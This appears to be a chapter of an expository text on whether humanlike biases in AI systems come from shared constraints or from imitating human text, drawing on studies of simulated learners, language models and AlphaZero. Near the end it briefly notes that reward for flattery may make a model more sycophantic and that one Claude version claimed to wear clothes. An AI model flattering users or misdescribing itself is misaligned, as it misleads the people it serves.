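Experimenters can make the conditions more equal for people and networks. In the experiment on shape and texture, people saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a pattern of noise. The short exposure and the noise limited feedback between brain areas, since the networks had no such feedback. Feather and colleagues asked people to name what they saw in a metamer, instead of asking whether it looked the same as the original, because someone might notice a difference that has nothing to do with recognizing the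 object.

Researchers find metamers and adversarial images by using a network's weights to calculate how to change each pixel. They can't do this with a person's brain, so people may have similar weaknesses that nobody has found. This objection applies less to the tests of shape, texture and shared mistakes, in which researchers showed people and networks the same images without searching for a particular network's weaknesses.

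Some differences have shrunk as models and datasets have grown. A few years before Li and colleagues' experiment, people easily beat networks on unfamiliar images. In the experiment, the best models matched or beat the best of 19 people on the new distortions overall. In Klein and colleagues' reanalysis, the network whose mistakes were most like people's had learned from captioned photographs. People write most captions, so part of this resemblance may come from imitation.

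Greater accuracy has not made the mistakes of vision models much more human. Li and colleagues found that error consistency between people and newer models ranged from 0 to 0.4, the same range as for older models. They think the best models now use several cues, probably including the background, and that these models' superior performance is a sign of less humanlike vision. Part of the gap may reflect the difference in accuracy, since the best models far outperformed people on three of the six distortions, which limits how high error consistency can be. In 2026, Bosch and colleagues still listed the texture bias of conventionally trained networks among the systematic differences between networks and people. They don't expect more data and capacity alone to remove such differences.

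## Simulated learners without human data

If a language model gives up on a good option after one bad result, as people often do, it could be responding to the same constraints as people or imitating human text. A simulated learner that starts with no knowledge and receives only rewards can't be imitating anyone. If it still develops a human bias, the task and the learner's limits are enough to produce that bias. Such simulations are especially useful for studying biases because human writing is full of biases that a language model could imitate.

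Researchers can still influence the result when the learner has no human data to imitate. They choose the task, the learner's design and what counts as success, and any of these choices can produce the bias.

### The hot stove effect

A cat that burns itself on a hot stove may avoid cold stoves too, and so never learn that most stoves are harmless. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, use this *hot stove effect* to explain why people and organizations seem averse to risk and change. This aversion is usually explained as a dislike of risk or change in itself.

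A hypothetical learner can choose between a safe option, which always gives a reward of 0, and a risky one, which gives +1 or −1 with equal chance. It starts with the risky option and keeps choosing it until its average reward drops below 0. It then switches to the safe option and stays there, because the safe option's rewards can't change its estimate of the risky one.

Half of all learners lose on their first try and leave. Another eighth win once, then lose twice, and leave after the third try. The running total stays at 0 or above in only 252 of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely sequences of wins and losses over ten tries. So after ten choices, only 24.6% of learners still choose the risky option, although both options are equally good. Averaged over all learners, the estimated value of the risky option is about −0.49, compared with a true value of 0.

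These learners calculate their averages correctly. The bias arises because they correct overestimates of the risky option but not underestimates. A learner that overestimates the option keeps choosing it and gets evidence that corrects the estimate, while one that underestimates it stops choosing it and gets no more evidence.

A learner can underestimate an option without avoiding it completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner that samples an option twice, then ten more times if the first results were good but only once more if they were bad. The true average is again 0. If the first two payoffs average +1, the ten new ones dilute them to an expected final average of 2/12, or about 0.17. If they average −1, the single new payoff dilutes them much less, to an expected −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally likely, so the learner's estimates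 are too low on average. Denrell proves that this happens with any distribution of payoffs if a learner takes more samples the better its first results were. If it takes more samples after worse results, the bias reverses. For example, a teacher who gives extra tests only to pupils who did badly at first will tend to overrate her class.

More careful reasoning only partly solves the problem. An ideal Bayesian learner, which gives less weight to small samples, is right on average across all the cases it might face. But when the learners' expectations and the payoffs both follow a bell curve, most learners still underestimate, while a minority overestimate by a larger amount.

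The bias disappears if the learner also sees what the other option would have paid, or decides in advance how many samples to take. It also fades if the learner never completely stops sampling. But these remedies can require repeating bad experiences, as when a diner has to keep going back to restaurants that served her a bad meal.

Denrell cites research that uses the effect to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are. Someone who trusts a stranger and is cheated learns from it, but someone who wrongly distrusts a stranger never discovers the mistake. AI systems can be in the same position. A lender's program that learns from past loans gets no data on whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. A language model learning to predict text doesn't choose its training text, so this stage doesn't expose it to the effect. Reinforcement learning does, because the model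 gets rewards only for answers it tries.

Copies of an AI system can reduce the error by sharing what they learn. If a thousand robots each tried the risky option once and pooled the results, their average would usually be within about 0.06 of the true value. They might still abandon the option, but they would underestimate its value very little.

### Learning from good and bad news

The hot stove effect needs no bias in how the learner treats each result. People seem to have one anyway. Psychologists often describe learning from rewards with a simple rule, in which an estimate *V* becomes

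*V* + *α*(*r* − *V*)

after a reward *r*. The learning rate *α* sets how far the estimate moves towards the new result. If *V* is 0.5, *r* is 1 and *α* is 0.2, the new estimate is 0.6. In experiments with slot machines, people's choices fit this rule better if it has two learning rates. For the machine they chose, people seem to learn more from results that are better than expected. Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017), in *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, also showed people what the other machine would have paid, and for that machine they learned more from bad results. Both tendencies favour whatever confirms the person's choice.

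In *A Normative Account of Confirmation Bias During Reinforcement Learning*, Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz (2022) used simulations to test whether this bias makes a learner perform worse. Their learners chose repeatedly between two machines and saw both results each time. In one case, the better machine paid out on 65% of plays and the other on 35%. A learner that used a learning rate of 0.25 for all results correctly estimated the better machine's payout rate at about 0.65. A learner that used 0.35 for results that confirmed its choice and 0.15 for results that didn't overestimated the better machine, at about 0.8, and underestimated the worse one, but it chose the better machine more often than the unbiased learner did.

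The reason is that the learners' choices were noisy. They picked machine 1 with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(*V*₁ − *V*₂)/*β*))

where *β* is the amount of noise. If *β* is 0.3 and the estimates differ by 0.3, the learner picks the better machine 73% of the time. If the bias stretches the difference to 0.6, this rises to 88%. The estimates are less accurate, but noise is less likely to reverse the choice.

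At three levels of noise, the best biased learners earned 1.6% to 5.5% more than a learner that averaged all past results. Without noise, they earned about 0.2% less. The advantage also held when the machines' payout rates swapped or drifted, and when there were more than two machines, but not over very short periods.

Too much bias is harmful, because a learner can become convinced that the worse machine is better and discount all evidence to the contrary. For a learner whose choices have no noise, Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that this can happen when the ratio of the two learning rates exceeds

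√[ (1/*q* − 1) / (1/*p* − 1) ]

where *p* and *q* are the payout rates of the better and worse machines. For payout rates of 90% and 10%, the limit is 9. For 60% and 40%, it is only 1.5, so a bias that is harmless when the choice is easy can be a trap when it is close.

Most of the people in the 2017 experiment had learning rates close to the best ones for their own level of noise. This fits the shared-constraint argument, but an AI system would have to share the noise in people's choices, because a program that always picks the option with the higher estimate gains nothing from the bias. The effect of the bias also depends on the feedback. Cazé and van der Meer found in earlier simulations that when learners see only the result of their own choice, optimism helps at some payout rates and pessimism at others.

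*The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning* (Palminteri and Lebreton, 2022) reports a similar asymmetry in several species. This could be convergence, but mammals may instead have inherited it from a common ancestor.

### Claude in the casino

*In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) tested Claude 1.3, a language model from 2023, on slot machine tasks. Before each choice, the model received a list of the results so far. Its weights stayed fixed, so it could learn only from this list. The researchers fitted the rule with two learning rates to its choices. The rate was 0.87 for results better than expected and 0.10 for results worse than expected. People in a matching experiment also learned more from better-than-expected results, but their bias was weaker.

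When the list also included results for the machine Claude hadn't chosen, the bias reversed for that machine, as it does in people. In a third task, the list included plays by "someone else", and Claude's choices showed no asymmetry in learning from the good and bad results of those plays. People also treat good and bad news more evenly when they didn't make the choice.

Claude had learned from human text, so it could have picked up any of these patterns by imitation. But Schubert and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch, using only slot machine tasks. Reinforcement learning adjusted their weights over many tasks with randomly chosen payout rates, until they could learn a new task from its results alone. These networks showed all three patterns and earned more than either Claude or people. The patterns therefore don't require human data, though Claude may still have copied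 them from human text, even if training on tasks like these could also have produced them.

Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that some other process could produce the pattern of learning rates. For example, a gambler who has found the better machine has good reason to stay with it after a loss. When the learning rule is fitted to these choices, the gambler may appear to ignore bad news, even if they keep an accurate count of wins and losses. The networks certainly share a pattern of choices with people, but the explanation of that pattern in terms of beliefs is less certain.

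### Bees that avoid risk

In an experiment by Leslie Real, bumblebees could visit blue or yellow artificial flowers. Every blue flower held 2 microlitres of nectar, while a third of the yellow ones held 6 microlitres and the rest were empty. The two colours held the same amount on average, but the bees made about 85% of their visits to blue flowers. Economists usually explain such choices by assuming that each extra drop is worth less to the bee than the one before, so 6 microlitres are worth less than three times as much as 2.

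In *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments*, Niv, Joel and colleagues (2002) built simulated bees without this assumption. Each bee had a small network that guided its flight and 28 genes that set the network's connections and its rule for learning. The bee landed 100 times in a field of blue and yellow flowers. Bees that collected more nectar were more likely to become parents, and their offspring inherited a mixture of both parents' genes, with some random changes, but not what the parents had learned. At some point in each bee's life, the two types of flower swapped contents, so a bee with fixed preferences would do badly.

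Five of ten runs evolved bees that learned from nectar. When Niv and colleagues tested these bees on new flowers, the bees avoided the type whose nectar varied. Selection had not directly favored avoiding risk, and the same behavior appeared in bees that evolved in a world without risky flowers. Niv and colleagues attribute the behavior to fast learning, which the bees needed because the flowers changed.

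In the extreme case, a bee that judges each type of flower only by its last visit will leave yellow flowers as soon as it finds an empty one. Two-thirds of yellow flowers are empty, so this happens quickly, and the bee goes back to yellow only by chance. A slow learner would average over many visits and find no difference between the types, but it would take longer to notice when the flowers had swapped.

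This suggests that a machine that must learn quickly from its own choices may avoid risk even if its designers gave it no such preference. The prediction covers only risks the machine learns about from experience. A person who refuses a bet after hearing the exact odds doesn't need to learn them from past choices, so this kind of risk aversion needs another explanation.

### Stopping early

Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths use resource-rational analysis to explain why people anchor on an irrelevant number. They propose that people adjust the number step by step. Each adjustment takes time and usually improves the guess less than the one before, so it can make sense to stop early.

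Suppose a woman's starting guess for the price of a sofa is $100 too high, and each adjustment halves the remaining error. If an adjustment costs her effort worth $20, her total loss is:

| Adjustments | Remaining error | Effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| 1 | $50 | $20 | $70 |
| 2 | $25 | $40 | $65 |
| 3 | $12.50 | $60 | $72.50 |

She does best to stop after two adjustments, when her guess is still $25 too high. If each adjustment cost only $5 in effort, she would make four, and her guess would end up about $6 too high. She doesn't know in advance how far off her starting guess is, so she may have to settle on a fixed number of adjustments that usually works. If she started $200 too high and made two adjustments, she would still be $50 too high, so a higher starting number leads to a higher answer.

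The bias therefore depends on the assumptions that the mind starts from the number it has just heard and that each step away from it takes effort. We would not expect an AI system to anchor if it computes a price directly from a description of the sofa. If it does anchor, we should look for a different cause, such as imitation.

### Rewards chosen for the learner

Reinforcement learning usually takes the reward as given. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, instead ask which reward evolution should build into an animal. They separate *fitness*, which measures how well the animal does over its life, from the internal reward that it learns from. The *optimal reward* is

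*r*\* = arg max over *r* of E[*F*(*h*)]

Here *h* is the life history of a learner that uses the reward *r*, *F*(*h*) is the fitness it achieves, and the average covers all the environments it might be born into. Finding *r*\* is the *optimal reward problem*.

In their main experiment, a simulated animal lived for 75,000 time steps in a grid of 36 squares, divided by barriers into four rooms. Food was always available in one corner and water in another, but the corners varied from one life to the next. At each step the animal could move, eat or drink. Eating removed its hunger for one step, and each step without hunger added one point of fitness. Drinking removed its thirst, but at each later step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again. Water added no fitness, but a thirsty animal couldn't eat.

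The animal began each life without knowing where anything was or what its actions did. It learned by *Q-learning*, a standard method that estimates how much future reward each action will bring in each situation. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave one value between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
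| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

An animal with this reward did better than any animal whose reward depended only on hunger. It was hungry most of the time, so the top row mattered most, and in that row thirst lowered the reward by 0.04. Every reward function that beat the best hunger-only reward included a penalty for thirst while hungry. But if being free of thirst was too rewarding, the animal kept drinking and didn't eat often enough.

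The penalty helps because it gives the animal quicker feedback. When only food brings reward, a drink leads to reward only after the animal has crossed the grid and eaten, and the animal needs many trips to learn the connection. Water was useful in every environment, so the search could build this into the reward, but the animal still had to learn where the water was.

In a second experiment, the animal had to open boxes to get food. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of its life. The best reward function made opening boxes rewarding in itself, so the animal practised on empty boxes and was ready when food appeared. An observer might well call this curiosity or play.

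### Why limits change the best goal

An agent's reward can differ from its designer's goal because people's preferences are hard to specify exactly, a familiar problem in AI safety that *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes. In the optimal reward problem, the designers can state their goal exactly but still achieve it better by giving the agent a different one.

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) attribute this to the agent's limits. They simulated a bird that searched three dead-end corridors for a worm. As soon as it ate the worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The designers' goal was for the bird to eat as many worms as possible. In one experiment, the bird couldn't see the worm until it reached it and couldn't remember where it had just looked. Sorg and colleagues searched for the best mixture of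 two rewards, one for eating and one for doing something the bird hadn't done recently in that place.

| Agent | Worms per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Random movement | 60 |
| Limited bird, reward for eating only | 0.1 |
| Limited bird, best internal reward | 745 |
| Bird that keeps track of where it has looked | 1,153 |

The best reward function gave novelty almost seven times as much weight as food. A simulated bird rewarded only for eating worms ate fewer of them than one that moved at random, while a bird rewarded mostly for novelty ate thousands of times as many.

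Another experiment let the bird see the worm and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. Giving the bird an internal reward that differed from the designers' goal had no effect if it didn't plan at all, and a large effect if it could plan a few steps ahead. Once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach the worm from anywhere, the designers' goal worked as well as any other. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, agents without limits never need a goal different from their designers' goal.

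If so, a machine with fewer limits than an animal has less need for rewards such as thirst or curiosity. The best reward can also change as a learner improves. In one case in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), the reward first penalizes only the worst action, then the second worst once the learner has stopped choosing the worst. So two systems with the same final goal may need different internal rewards because they have different limits or because one has learned more.

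### What the researchers built in

The researchers who designed these learners knew which biases people have, so we should ask how much of the result came from their design choices, as with the networks that developed grid cells.

Singh's team decided that thirst would stop the animal from eating and let the reward depend only on hunger and thirst. The search could therefore find the right penalty for thirst but not a reward based on anything else, such as a fear of corners. Sorg's team chose rewards they expected to help with each limit. To address this, they added a standard test they had not designed, in which a jointed arm must swing its tip above a line. A reward for height helped there too, except when the learner's representation of the arm's position was extremely coarse. Schubert's team trained its networks on the same kinds of task it later used to test them.

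The best way to guard against building the answer into a simulation is to change the conditions and see whether the bias changes as the theory predicts. By this test, the evidence for the hot stove effect is the strongest. A proof establishes the effect for many kinds of payoff, and the effect reverses when the learner samples more after bad results. The advantage of confirmation bias disappears without noise, and the advantage of a separate internal reward disappears when the bird can plan far enough ahead. The evidence from the evolved bees is weaker because it depends on one network design and half of the runs produced no learning.

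Showing that a bias would be useful also doesn't establish that people have it for that reason. In *Constraints on Perfection*, the biologist Richard Dawkins lists reasons to be cautious about assuming that traits are optimal. Schubert and colleagues note that people sometimes keep an optimistic bias in situations where it isn't rational. People may be applying a habit that works elsewhere. If so, we need to know where they acquired it to predict whether a machine would too.

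Many human biases are missing from these simulations. People judge an operation differently when a doctor says 90% of patients survive than when she says 10% die. A learner that receives only payoffs can't show this *framing effect*, because it never encounters two descriptions of the same fact. These simulations also don't produce *hindsight bias*, the feeling of having known the outcome all along, or a preference for one's own group that comes from loyalty rather than lack of contact with outsiders. Researchers may yet derive such biases from shared constraints, but they would need learners that use language, remember their own earlier beliefs, or depend on one another.

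## Language models and the imitation of human text

The small transformers that Schubert's team trained on slot machines developed a humanlike bias without any human text. Commercial language models learn from enormous amounts of human text, so the cause of a humanlike bias in them is harder to identify.

A model that prefers a sure gain to a gamble, as people do, may be imitating human writing. Or it may have converged on this preference because it faces pressures that would have produced the preference even without human text to imitate. A third possibility is that the preference comes from learning to predict text, which can produce errors that people don't make, such as GPT-4's trouble with counting to 29, and errors that resemble human ones only by chance.

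### Telling the sources apart

People who are short of time often skip checks. Suppose a language model appears to do the same when a user writes that a report is due in five minutes. It may have learned this from stories and emails in which hurried people skip checks. Or its developers may have penalized long answers during reinforcement learning, so that it too was trained under a form of time pressure. Or the deadline may make no difference, and the model may write a familiar number where the report needs an unusual one because familiar numbers are common in text.

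Researchers could change the model's training or its situation and see what happens to the behavior. The three explanations predict different results:

| Change | Imitation | Shared pressure | Text prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train without human text | Behavior disappears | Behavior stays if the pressure does | Errors follow whatever is common in the new data |
| Remove the pressure but keep the text | Behavior stays | Behavior disappears | Behavior stays |
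| Test a situation nobody writes about | Behavior weakens, unless the model learned a general rule | Behavior stays | Answers drift towards common text |
| Replace prediction with reinforcement learning | Behavior fades if it lowers reward | Depends on whether the reward brings the same pressure | Behavior fades |

Removing the pressure is the clearest way to tell imitation from convergence. If a model trained without the penalty on long answers still rushes when it reads about a deadline, the penalty did not cause the rushing.

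Testing a model in an unfamiliar situation provides weaker evidence, because a model can imitate people without copying passages. A novelist who has never read about a deadline on Mars can still describe how an engineer there would behave, and a model that has learned how people generally behave may be able to do the same. In Li, Yao and colleagues' *The Other Mind*, larger language models judged the similarity of years on a roughly logarithmic scale, as people judge many quantities. On such a scale, going from 10 to 20 years away is as big a step as going from 100 to 200. The researchers say the training data don't directly specify such patterns. But people presumably write much more about recent years than distant ones, and this alone might teach a model to distinguish recent years more finely.

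Reinforcement learning is also an ambiguous test, since it can remove a copied habit and add a new pressure at the same time. Developers usually apply it after prediction training, so copied habits may survive it.

The sources can also combine. People skip checks because their time is limited, so a model that copies them skips checks too, even though it may not be short of time.

### Linda and the black cab

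In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave the early large language model 12 short problems, many from famous psychology experiments. One describes Linda as outspoken, bright and politically active. People tend to think she is more likely to be both a bank teller and a feminist than a bank teller, which is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. GPT-3 made the same mistake. It solved six of the 12 problems, and its six errors were all ones people commonly make.

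GPT-3's training text probably included these problems or similar ones, and small changes to them led to errors unlike those people make. One problem states that 15% of a city's cabs are blue and 85% are green. When Binz and Schulz asked how likely it was that a cab in an accident was black, GPT-3 answered 20%. In another problem, it chose the correct two of four cards to turn over to test a rule, but chose a wrong pair when the researchers listed the cards in a different order.

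They also tested GPT-3 for six biases that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found in people's choices between gambles. It showed three of them, including a preference for guaranteed outcomes and a framing effect. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) similarly found that GPT-3 showed several human effects, such as priming, but not anchoring. If the model simply copied people, it is unclear why it copied only some of their biases. The absence of anchoring fits the theory that people anchor because they adjust a first guess step by step, which GPT-3 may not have needed to do. But a bias can also be missing because the model is too weak to learn it, so these studies could not settle the question.

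### Eighteen dollars or twenty-one

Suppose one slot machine pays about $18 and always appears next to a worse machine, while another pays about $21 and always appears next to a better one. When people later choose between these two, they often take the $18 machine. They seem to have learned not only how much each machine paid but also how it compared with its neighbor. Psychologists call this *relative value encoding*.

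In *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2025) tested four language models, including GPT-4, on five tasks of this kind. Before each choice, the prompt listed the past results for every machine. One version of the prompt also stated which machine had done better in each round. In four of the five tasks, models given these comparisons were more likely than an ideal player to choose machines that had beaten their neighbors. The fifth task could not reveal this bias, because the machine that had usually beaten its neighbors was never the worse choice. Without the comparisons, the models showed the bias in two tasks.

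A simple formula described most of the models' choices well:

value = (1 − *ω*) × absolute payoff + *ω* × relative payoff

Both payoffs are on a scale from 0 to 1. If payoffs range from $12 to $39, the $18 machine has an absolute payoff of 0.22 and the $21 machine 0.33. Their relative payoffs are 1 and 0, because the $18 machine pays more than its neighbor and the $21 machine pays less. Without the comparisons, the average *ω* was about 0.11, which makes the two machines almost equal in value. With the comparisons, it was about 0.26, which gives the $18 machine a value of 0.42 and the $21 machine 0.25.

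The comparisons raised the models' accuracy on choices within the original pairs from 75% to 82%, but lowered their accuracy on later choices among all the machines from 77% to 73%. People face the same trade-off. GPT-4 was the most capable of the four models and had the strongest bias. In a shorter version of one task, it chose the $21 machine over the $18 one only once in 57 runs.

People have to remember past results, which might explain why they store a simple comparison instead of an amount. The models didn't have to remember the results, because the prompt listed them all, but they still showed the bias, which points towards imitation. However, the prompt also told the models not to explain their choice, so they couldn't write out any arithmetic. *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) had earlier found the bias in two models, and Hayes and colleagues report that the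 bias almost disappeared in that study when the prompt told the models to estimate the expected payoffs before choosing. Limited computation, which people also face, could therefore be part of the cause.

Some animals also show relative value encoding, and they can't have learned it from text. Researchers could separate the effects of imitation from those of shared task constraints by giving these tasks to networks never trained on human text, as Schubert's team did for confirmation bias.

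### Swapping the last stage of training

Hayes and colleagues also found the bias in a model that had been through only *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Fine-tuning* then makes most models more useful by training them further, for example on instructions paired with good responses. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested which stage influences a model's biases more.

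They fine-tuned two models, OLMo and T5, on each of the two sets of instructions that developers had used to fine-tune them, repeating each combination three times with different random seeds. They then measured 32 biases. Each score compared a model's answers to a neutral question and to one designed to trigger the bias. In the anchoring test, for example, the neutral question asked what share of a budget to allocate to some purpose, and the other version first asked whether the share should be more than 74%.

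The researchers treated each model's scores as a point in space and measured the distances between points. Models with the same pretraining were an average of 1.18 apart, and those with different pretraining were 1.33 apart. The average was 1.24 for models with the same fine-tuning data and 1.28 for those with different fine-tuning data. So pretraining mattered more, but the groups still overlapped heavily. On a measure where 1 means complete separation and 0 means none, grouping by pretraining scored 0.10 and by fine-tuning 0.03. The pattern was the same in versions of two other models, Llama 2 and Mistral, that other developers had fine-tuned.

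This does not show that the biases came from imitation. Pretraining includes the human text, the prediction task and the design of the network, and OLMo and T5 differ in design as well as data. People also wrote some of the fine-tuning instructions, so all of the models learned from human writing. Itzhak and colleagues do not establish which part of pretraining matters.

After their original fine-tuning, the two models had opposite scores on one test of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo scored −0.32, and most versions kept the sign of their score when the researchers swapped the instructions. Both models had learned to predict human text, so learning to do so cannot by itself explain the direction of the bias, and the particular texts or the models' design must matter.

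James Betker, then at OpenAI, wrote that models trained for long enough on the same dataset converge to the same point whatever their design, and that their behavior is "determined by your dataset, nothing else" (quoted in Willison, 2024). This was an informal observation, not an experiment. If he is right, agreement between two language models is weak evidence of a shared pressure, since both may have copied it from the same texts.

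### Common answers and rare ones

GPT-4's trouble with 29 fits the prediction in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) that language models do better when the right answer is a common piece of text.

Suppose a model is decoding a message in which each letter stands for another, and it has to decide whether a word is "gnat" or "mat". The model reads the code fairly well, so the letters favor "gnat" by 10 to 1. But in ordinary text, "mat" is 50 times as likely to come next. If the model combines these odds, it will favor "mat" by 5 to 1 and get the answer wrong. A program that only applied the rule of the code would not be affected by how common the words are.

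McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, tested whether a language model still makes more errors on improbable text after reinforcement learning. They used an early version of o1, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems in steps before answering. On a code that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places, its accuracy was 92% for the most probable messages and 47% for the least probable.

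Earlier models had also done much worse on rare versions of a task, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. o1 was almost perfect on both versions, but it used far more tokens on the rare one. On a harder sorting task, where every word began with *i*, it was better at alphabetical than reverse alphabetical order.

This is roughly what we would expect if prediction training caused the errors and reinforcement learning only partly replaced that training. OpenAI has not published the full details of how it trained o1, but McCoy and colleagues assume the training included a lot of text prediction. Much stronger reasoning models have appeared since 2024, so o1's scores are a poor guide to how often current models make such errors. Models that check their work by running code could avoid many of them.

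These errors can look human, since someone reading bad handwriting may also see the word they expect. But a reader with time to check each letter can usually correct the mistake, while o1 still made many such errors after working through the code at length.

### Chess without human games

It is hard to remove the influence of human text from a language model, but chess allows a comparable experiment. DeepMind's AlphaZero became stronger than the best human players by playing against itself. It never saw a human game, so any ideas about play that it shares with human players can't come from imitation.

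McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts in AlphaZero's network by trying to predict them from weighted sums of its activations. They used positions from 100,000 games in a database. Some concepts were simple, such as whether a player could capture the opponent's queen. Others came from Stockfish, a chess program whose designers had written human knowledge into its scoring of positions. The activations accounted for very little of the variation in Stockfish's overall score early in training, but more than 75% of it after 64,000 of the million training steps.

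A second training run developed the concepts in much the same way. Early in training, the network judged who was winning mainly by the pieces each side had left. King safety and the freedom of the pieces to move became important only later. However, its preferred opening moves did not follow the history of human chess, so the network came to share concepts with people by a different route.

McGrath and colleagues caution that the network may not use every concept that researchers can predict from its activations. A search for human concepts also can't find any nonhuman concepts the network might use.

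Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, therefore searched for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They fed the network 17,184 positions from its own games and the same number from human games. The two sets were about equally varied, but activity in a late layer varied in 8,269 independent ways for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. The researchers then looked for concepts that this extra variation helped to describe, and kept those they could teach to another network.

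They turned the concepts into puzzles for four grandmasters, who tried some, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new ones. All four improved:

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each player had only 12 to 16 puzzles at each stage, so the fourth player's improvement was just one puzzle. Some of the new puzzles may also have been easier. Still, the grandmasters called some of the ideas new or unnatural. In one line of play, AlphaZero gives up its queen, the most valuable piece, for a long-term advantage in position. Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn to associate certain ideas with certain kinds of position, and that AlphaZero lacks these habits.

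The demands of chess were enough to produce many human concepts without training on human games, but not human habits about when to apply them. We can't assume that conversation would work the same way, because the fixed rules and clear result of chess exclude many ways of playing, whereas there are many ways to comfort a friend.

### The assistant as a character

A language model can continue a love letter, a police report or an argument between pirates. To make a chatbot, developers train it to write the replies of one character, a helpful AI assistant. Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that we should think of such chatbots as playing a role. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, similarly compares the model to an author and the assistant, named Claude, to a character in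 the author's novel.

Developers can't specify what the assistant should do in every situation. Sofroniew and colleagues think the model fills the gaps with what it has learned about people and humanlike characters. For example, one version of Claude claimed to be wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Imitation is by far the best explanation, because nothing about a language model's task or limits requires it to say it is wearing clothes.

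The assistant character also limits what the model imitates. Human text often describes people who are hungry or tired, and the model presumably learns what hunger and tiredness are. But according to Sofroniew and colleagues, the assistant often expresses enthusiasm or concern and rarely expresses such bodily states, except when a user asks it to play a role.

If this account is right, the assistant's traits can still affect more than its wording. Representing a customer's anger helps a model predict what the customer will write next, and in Anthropic's experiments such representations affected the assistant's behavior as well as its choice of words. Sofroniew and colleagues add that further training may have adapted these representations to guide the assistant's actions. A trait could therefore begin as imitation and remain because it is useful.

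The character account also suggests a way to separate imitation from the effects of text prediction. If a user asks a model to play a cautious accountant and then a reckless gambler, its attitude to risk should change with the role. Errors that come from predicting text should persist across roles, so a model playing a brilliant codebreaker would probably still read "gnat" as "mat".

### How far imitation carries

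Findings about people could also hold for AI systems because the systems imitate human text, though this would not be evidence for the shared-constraint argument. Someone who only wants to predict what a chatbot will do may not care why it resembles us. Imitation can even support that conclusion for more traits than shared constraints can, because it can carry over traits whose causes a machine lacks or whose causes nobody knows. For example, a model could pick up a framing effect from human text without sharing whatever produces the effect in people.

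*Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models* applies a theory of human politeness to language models. In this theory, a person giving feedback has to balance being informative, being kind and making a good impression. The theory could describe a chatbot's replies well even if the chatbot learned politeness entirely from human text.

But a model can imitate only what appears in its training text. People rarely write down how long they hesitated before answering a question, or which shelf they looked at first in a shop. They do write about unusual events, so murders are far more common in novels than in most people's lives. The text also includes psychology textbooks that explain common mistakes and how to avoid them. GPT-3 correctly answered the original version of the cab problem, which most people get wrong, possibly because it had seen the answer.

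A copied trait may also respond differently to attempts to change it, so a person and a model that make the same mistake may need different remedies. A tired accountant makes fewer mistakes after a night's sleep. A model that makes mistakes because it is writing as a tired accountant doesn't need sleep, but it might improve at once if the user wrote that the accountant had slept well.

Further training can also weaken imitation, but when Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instructions, the overall pattern of biases changed only modestly, so copied traits may be hard to remove with limited fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning could change more because it directly rewards results. If a model gets less reward whenever it picks the $18 machine over the $21 one, training will push it to stop. A bias that doesn't reduce reward faces no such pressure, and if users reward flattery, training may make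 the model more flattering than the people it learned from.

Reinforcement learning can also add new biases, such as the hot stove effect. A language model trained further to trade shares might lose a framing effect it had copied from people, but after a few early losses it might learn to avoid a market that is no worse than the others.

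## Emotions as control signals

Some psychologists and AI researchers think of an emotion as a signal that controls what a mind does next. A woman who smells smoke while writing a letter stops writing, forgets that she was hungry, and listens for sounds from the kitchen. Fear has changed her actions, attention and priorities. If any agent with several goals and limited attention needs such a signal, the shared-constraint argument may apply to emotions too. But a language model can also act frightened because it learned from stories about frightened people.

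### Why a mind needs interruptions

In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser objected that computer programs pursue one goal at a time, while human thinking serves many motives at once and is never free of feeling. Herbert Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, answered with an argument about design:

1. A person or animal has many needs.
2. It can attend to only a few things at a time, so it has to take its goals more or less in turn.
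3. The world is unpredictable and sometimes dangerous, so some needs can't wait their turn.
4. It therefore needs a process that keeps watch while it does other things and can make it drop what it is doing.

Simon identified much of what we call emotion with the working of this interrupt system.

A system that pursues goals one at a time needs some way to decide when to stop pursuing each one. A person looking for a job may stop when he finds the one he wanted, when he finds one that is good enough, when he runs out of time, or when everything he has tried has failed. Bodily needs can also be handled in turn if they arise early enough. An animal that can survive for three days without food and usually takes a day to find some must become hungry by the end of the second day.

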